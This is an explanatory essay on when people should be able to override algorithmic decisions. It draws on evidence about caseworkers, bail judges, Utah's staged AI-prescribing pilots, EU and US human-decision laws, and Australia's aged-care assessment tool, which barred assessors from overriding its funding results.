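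Budgets can also make decisions less consistent. In the table, the caseworker refuses an exception worth 2 in the first two cases but grants one in cases 4 and 9. These households differ only in when they arrived.

Pokharel and colleagues studied how caseworkers in St. Louis placed homeless households between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers sent households either to emergency shelters or to transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The researchers fitted a simple decision tree to these placements and counted any departure from its prediction as an override. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds of an override of any kind were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

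This fits the idea that people ration exceptions and make more of them when places are available. But the caseworkers had no formal budget for exceptions and no algorithm to override, since the "default" was a summary of their own habits. Pokharel and colleagues also acknowledge that households that had waited over the weekend might have needed different treatment on Monday. The data don't measure whether the overrides helped, so they can't show that a budget would help.

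### Approvals, reasons and caps

Institutions can discourage overrides without counting them, by requiring a supervisor's approval or a written reason. The effect depends on which overrides people give up. The reviewer in the first section overrides 200 of 1,000 recommendations and is right on 80 of them, while the algorithm alone is right 85% of the time.

| Overrides that the requirement stops | Right overrides left | Wrong overrides left | Final accuracy |
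|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 120 | 81% |
| Half of the right and half of the wrong | 40 | 60 | 83% |
| A quarter of the right and three-quarters of the wrong | 60 | 30 | 88% |
| Three-quarters of the right and a quarter of the wrong | 20 | 90 | 78% |

A requirement that stops right and wrong overrides equally can only bring accuracy closer to the algorithm's 85%. To do better than the algorithm, it has to make people drop their worse overrides and keep their better ones. It might do the opposite if a timid expert gives up good overrides while a confident amateur goes ahead with bad ones.

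There is little field evidence on the effects of requiring approval or written reasons for overrides. We don't know whether Allegheny County's hotline workers would have dismissed more of the mistaken flags if they hadn't needed a supervisor's approval. In Kentucky, judges could meet the legal requirement for written reasons with two words.

A sincere reason for an override can also be wrong. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* reports that after a product sells out, supermarket staff order less than an automated system proposes, which harms performance. The paper attributes the smaller orders to *censorship bias*, in which the sales record understates demand because sales stop when the shelf is empty. An employee could truthfully write "low sales last week", and a supervisor seeing the same record would probably approve. Written reasons are more useful if someone later checks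 which ones preceded good results.

Requiring a reason only for overrides also makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it, which is a problem when the algorithm is often wrong. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). A measure that only discouraged disagreement might have made their decisions worse.

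People may also override recommendations because they don't have time to consider each one. Most managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to override a pricing tool when they had too many recommendations to check, according to IESE Business School. Giving managers fewer recommendations to check might prevent more bad overrides than making them fill out a form.

A cap on the size of each change reduces the harm from large mistakes, but it also prevents large corrections that are justified. Suppose a lender lets its officers change a recommended credit limit by no more than 20%. If the model recommends £10,000, an officer who wrongly wants to double it can add only £2,000. But an officer who learns that the borrower has just lost its only customer cannot cut the limit below £8,000. The second case resembles Meehl's broken leg, where a person knows a decisive fact that the model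 lacks.

A lender could avoid some of this problem by capping only increases. In the slider experiment, suppliers made much larger increases than reductions on average, and took greater risks to win contested customers. A cap on increases, which Costello and colleagues did not test, would have limited those risks and perhaps the additional sales too.

### Discretion that depends on a person's record

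Some people override well, so an institution could give them more freedom and others less. The bail study supports this idea, because judges who did better in the first half of their cases tended to do better in the second. However, showing that skill differs across a group is much easier than identifying which individuals have it.

An official whose overrides are right half the time adds nothing, but would still get at least 12 of 20 right by luck 25% of the time. Among 60 such officials, about 15 would look good enough to promote. Each would have only about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 right. But an official who overrides one recommendation in five needs 500 cases to make 100 overrides, or 1,000 cases to have 100 with known outcomes if the institution learns only half of them. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still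 too noisy to rely on.

Outcomes are also slow to appear. Researchers studying parole in Georgia followed people for three years, and one of Allegheny's models predicted removals from home within two years. By the time an official's record is complete, the institution may have changed its algorithm, and the official's old overrides may be a poor guide to how well they would override the new algorithm.

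Selective labels create a worse problem, because a judge's record shows mistaken releases but not needless detentions. A court that extended discretion to judges with few known mistakes would reward those who detain more people and give other judges a reason to do the same. Comparing judges who handle similar cases can correct for this, but only if there are many cases and the court assigns them more or less at random.

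An expert's skill can also change within a week. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates an expert whose accuracy falls during each working day, partly recovers after the midday break, and recovers less towards the end of the week. This pattern comes from a study of tired radiologists. The paper's system passed more cases to the expert when the expert was accurate and decided more cases itself as the expert tired, while a simpler system passed on an almost constant share. A real hospital would need still more data to estimate this pattern for each doctor.

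An institution could build records faster by giving everyone some files with known answers, though people may behave differently when they suspect a test. It could also let officials with limited authority record the overrides they would have made, so that they can earn more authority. A less drastic option is to show people their own results. When Zara redesigned its dashboards to give managers clearer feedback on revenue, adherence increased among those who had overridden the tool most.

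### Staged review in Utah

Institutions can also have a person approve every decision at first, then relax the review as the algorithm builds up a record. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026 with an AI from Nolla Health, a start-up that treats mild to moderate acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments for adults, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

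*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor checks them afterwards every day. Becker's Hospital Review says this second stage lasts until the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it covers approximately the next 500. After that, doctors check a sample each week.

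A doctor is involved before treatment only for the first 100 patients. Later reviews can correct a treatment or stop the pilot, but the patient may already have used the medicine, which is easier to accept for acne cream than for heart drugs.

The first stage can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if they found none in 600, it could still be as high as about 0.5%. Weekly samples may also take time to reveal a new problem. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong and doctors checked 20 a week, each sample would have about a one-in-three chance of including a wrong one.

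Another Utah pilot has explicit conditions for moving to the next stage. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, which they review before they take effect, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. These conditions are strict, but an AI with which doctors would disagree 3% of the time in the long run would still pass the first test about one time in eight.

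Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but a doctor who sees the recommendation first may approve a mistake. Doctors also disagree among themselves, and in a third pilot, clinicians agreed with an AI from the company Doctronic as often as they agreed with one another, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. That could mean the AI is about as good as the clinicians or that it shares their errors. Having doctors write their own prescription before seeing the AI's would provide better evidence, but it would take more work.

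In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and the company had to demonstrate safety before each new stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage and had produced no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later stages, when doctors would no longer approve every renewal.

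## Laws that require a human decision, and an Australian scheme that barred overrides

Utah's pilots move the final decision from doctors to an algorithm in stages, but many institutions have less choice because the law determines who must decide. European and some American laws require a person to make certain decisions, or to be able to reject an algorithm's output. Australian law, by contrast, has barred assessors since November 2025 from changing the level of home care that an algorithm assigns to an older person.

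### Legal rights to a human decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

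Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "accept" on every recommendation. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant facts. The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only calculated scores, and banks decided whom to lend to. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. A score that banks usually follow can therefore fall under Article 22 even when someone at the bank has final authority.

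The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

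These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't require evidence that overrides improve decisions. It requires developers to make overseers aware of automation bias but doesn't mention algorithm aversion. Yet in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people lost far more right answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. A fixed limit on the number of overrides may also be hard to reconcile with a power to override "in any particular situation", even if the limit would make decisions more accurate.

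The United States has no equivalent general law, but some states require people to make particular decisions. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation first.

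A clinician's signature doesn't guarantee that the clinician considered the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software that compared tests with diagnoses. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to exercise medical judgement. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and took place only after treatment.

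### Whether a required human protects anyone

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, some banned decisions made by an algorithm alone, some required that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. All relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which Green concluded people mostly can't do.

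Green's larger objection is that officials who expect a reviewer to catch mistakes may approve a tool they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score with a secret formula, partly because the judges could disagree with it. If such a tool harms someone, the agency can blame the reviewer for not overriding it, and the vendor can say that the tool only offered advice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

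The evidence supports Green's first claim on average, but not in every setting. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, but Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many wrong scores. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we seldom know which tools a government would have rejected without the promise of human oversight.

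Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency could adopt the tool. This would move most of the scrutiny from individual decisions to the choice of system, though Green doesn't propose leaving flawed algorithms to decide alone.

People who defend a right to a human decision can accept much of this, because their main arguments don't depend on accuracy. One argument is that an official should be accountable for the result. Another is that people should be able to contest it, since someone who has been refused help may know a relevant fact that the form didn't cover, and needs a person who can listen and change the result. A third, based on rights, is that respect for people requires somebody to consider their particular circumstances. On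 this view, a rule that nobody may depart from can wrong a person even when the result is correct.

The three arguments call for different arrangements. Accountability requires real final authority, because it makes little sense to hold an official accountable for a result she couldn't change. Contestability doesn't require every front-line official to have that authority, since an appeal officer could hear objections and make exceptions while first decisions stayed consistent. But an appeal helps only people who know about it and have the energy to use it. If respect requires individual attention, somebody has to consider every case, including those where nobody complains.

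### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. A trained assessor visits or phones the person and completes the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests, with their answers. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority for receiving a place. The decision is issued by an *assessment delegate*, the official with the legal power to make it.

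Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had buttons for overriding them, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged-care news site. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* reports that officials later told senators the government had removed the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, a year before that guidance. The ban took effect on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act.

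Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law explain how the ban works. The Act lets delegates decide a person's funding level, but they must use the method in the government's rules, which is the algorithm. Under a new assessment manual, issued the day before the Act took effect, assessors may override the result only to recommend short-term restorative care, end-of-life care, transition care, or permanent residential care if they are not also recommending ongoing home support. They may not move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another, such as from level 3 to level 4.

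At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has completed the tool properly and that the answers describe the person accurately. She distinguished this check from the algorithm's result, saying the assessor's decision "is to run the algorithm". Assessors can write notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding.

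An assessor's private information can therefore affect the funding only if one of the tool's questions asks for it. The new fact in Meehl's broken-leg example would go in a free-text box, where it couldn't change the result.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the scheme's decisions would probably count as solely automated, because the delegate has no authority to change them, though a government could still authorise them by law. The EU's AI Act might not apply, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and the department insists that it isn't artificial intelligence. An older person denied care has the same reasons to want a human decision whether the tool uses written rules or a neural network.

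### The department's reasons

The department's main argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often got "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved level four, the highest of the old home-care packages, in about 20% to 25% of cases nationally, but in as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had received more funding than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

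These figures make noise plausible but don't measure it. They compare whole jurisdictions, some of which have older or sicker populations, rather than people with similar needs. Some people may also have left money unspent because they couldn't find a provider, not because they didn't need care. The department could have measured the noise directly by sending two assessors to the same people and counting how often the assessors chose different levels.

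Banning overrides also doesn't remove the variation in assessors' answers. About 24% of assessments took place by phone, so the assessor couldn't look inside the fridge or watch the person climb a step. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. Suppose a score of 50 separates two funding levels. If one assessor's answers give a person 48 points and another's give 52, a small difference in judgement will change the level of care the person receives.

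Limited funding is another reason to restrict overrides. If assessors moved 100 people up a level, at an extra A$10,000 a year each, the A$1 million could instead have paid for 40 new places at A$25,000 each. Assessors see the person who needs more help but not the people who have to wait longer, so even a well-meaning assessor might make too many exceptions.

This argument supports a limit on spending, but it doesn't show that the algorithm gives the money to the right people. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the system, accepted in a submission to the Senate that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent, but concluded that features such as the tool ration care and limit government spending (*Inquiry into the Support at Home Program*, 2026).

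### What the department had tested

The department often points out that the algorithm draws on more than 22,000 assessments. These assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The released documents include a review of the data by the analytics consultancy Taylor Fry.

Taylor Fry examined whether the data were complete and reliable enough to build a classification system, but did not review the model the department would build from them. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without setting funding directly, and it considered such a period prudent before full implementation. It also noted that assessors seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

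In its review, Taylor Fry listed as an important consideration that a person might still make the final funding decision. Its remit did not include assessing whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. The department therefore needed other evidence to justify the ban on overrides.

*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports evidence to the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. The 2023 trial collected answers to the tool's questions, and the department built the funding algorithm afterwards, so the department and its critics may both be right. Trialling a questionnaire shows whether assessors can complete it, but not whether the resulting funding levels meet people's needs. Later changes to the algorithm also drew on more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25.

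### Requests for review

People who disagree with a decision can ask the department to review it. By the time of the hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests since November 2025. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. Liao gives a later total of 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The table shows the results of the 606 reviews the department had finalised by early June 2026.

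| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Result not given | 65 |
| Total | 606 |

The department changed 22% of all the decisions in these reviews, or 59% of those it is known to have either changed or upheld. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, and some who withdrew may have got what they wanted in another way. The department may also have changed some decisions to correct an assessor's data entry rather than an error in the algorithm.

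Few people ask for a review. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate, there were about 117,000 in these seven months, and fewer than one in 100 led to a request. This doesn't mean that the unchallenged assessments were right. The Inspector-General argues that relying on complaints puts too great a burden on older people, especially those who are vulnerable or have had traumatic experiences with institutions. Someone with dementia and no family nearby is among the least likely to appeal and may be harmed most by a low score.

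The Inspector-General also found a gap in the new Act's rights protections. The Act's Statement of Rights imposes duties on care providers but not on the government when it sets policy. The Act directs the government to build a system that respects those rights, but specifies no consequences if the government fails to do so.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

The government began to add exceptions on 3 June 2026, when it announced a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. The disease can progress quickly, so a person's abilities on the day of the assessment may be a poor guide to the care they will need by the time funding arrives.

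A broader change on 29 June let delegates return an assessment for correction and see both the original and new results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Until then, the software locked each assessment once the assessor had finished it, even if somebody later noticed a mistake. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "potential workaround" that let the department avoid admitting a problem.

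Corrections of this kind can fix a typing error or add a missed diagnosis, but they don't help if the answers are right and the algorithm gives them too little weight. They could also be used as hidden overrides. An assessor who thinks the funding is too low, and knows which answers affect it, might describe the person as slightly less mobile until the level rises. There is no evidence that assessors have done this, but the department had just begun to show them more about how their answers affected the results. Adjusting answers would hide a disagreement that an open override would record, make the algorithm look right, and corrupt the data that developers might use to improve it.

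### The Senate's bill

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with support from the Greens, the conservative opposition and Pocock. That morning, the Labor government had offered to allow human intervention only in "outlier" cases, according to *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), a statement from the Australian Greens, one of the bill's sponsors.

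According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a backdated reassessment.

An override that can only raise funding, much like California's rule for insurers, reflects a judgement that leaving someone without care is a worse error than overfunding them. Assessors could correct underestimates but not overestimates, so spending would rise unless the government lengthened the queue or made the algorithm stricter. If the algorithm sets funding too low for nearly everyone, as Open Forum's article suggests it may, changing it would be fairer than relying on overrides, because the correction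 would reach every applicant, including those with a timid or overworked assessor.

Ageing Australia, an industry body for care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These may reveal particular faults, but they can't show how often the tool is wrong, because providers had no reason to collect cases in which it was right or gave someone too much.

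The Senate's vote did not change the law, because a bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In October, assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers led to results.

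The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations to demand unlawful welfare repayments. The inquiry had called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

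The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The department defended its testing by citing the 22,000 trial assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that these predated both the current tool and the current law.

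The Ombudsman argued for an override on grounds of fairness, transparency and the lack of a remedy. Those are good reasons, but they don't show whether delegates would make better funding decisions than the algorithm. The Ombudsman did not check whether the algorithm put people at clinically appropriate levels, or estimate how often it failed to. The department has no better evidence. It could not tell senators how often delegates had challenged a result, and it has published no comparison of accuracy with and without overrides. The department may be right that overrides made funding inconsistent, and its critics may also be right that the algorithm denies people care they need.

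### The next decisions

The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) inquiry was due to report on 24 November 2026. Two days later, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported the committee's recommendation that clinicians be able to override the algorithms. According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law and linked flawed scoring to delays in care and premature admissions to hospitals and residential homes. The article also cautions, much as Green does, that giving clinicians an override would not fix the scoring itself.

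The government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This could keep most decisions uniform while giving someone authority over unusual ones, but its usefulness will depend on who can use it and how narrowly officials define "exceptional". The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people receiving care, has asked for clearer rights of appeal and for independent advocates to take part in the government's escalation process.

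The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could take a random sample of new assessments and ask the delegate in each case to record the level they would choose if they were free to override. Two experienced clinicians would then assess the person separately, without knowing the delegate's choice or the algorithm's result. If the delegates' changes usually brought funding closer to the clinicians' assessments, that would be evidence for restoring the override. If the two clinicians often disagreed, the department's concern about consistency would be better supported.
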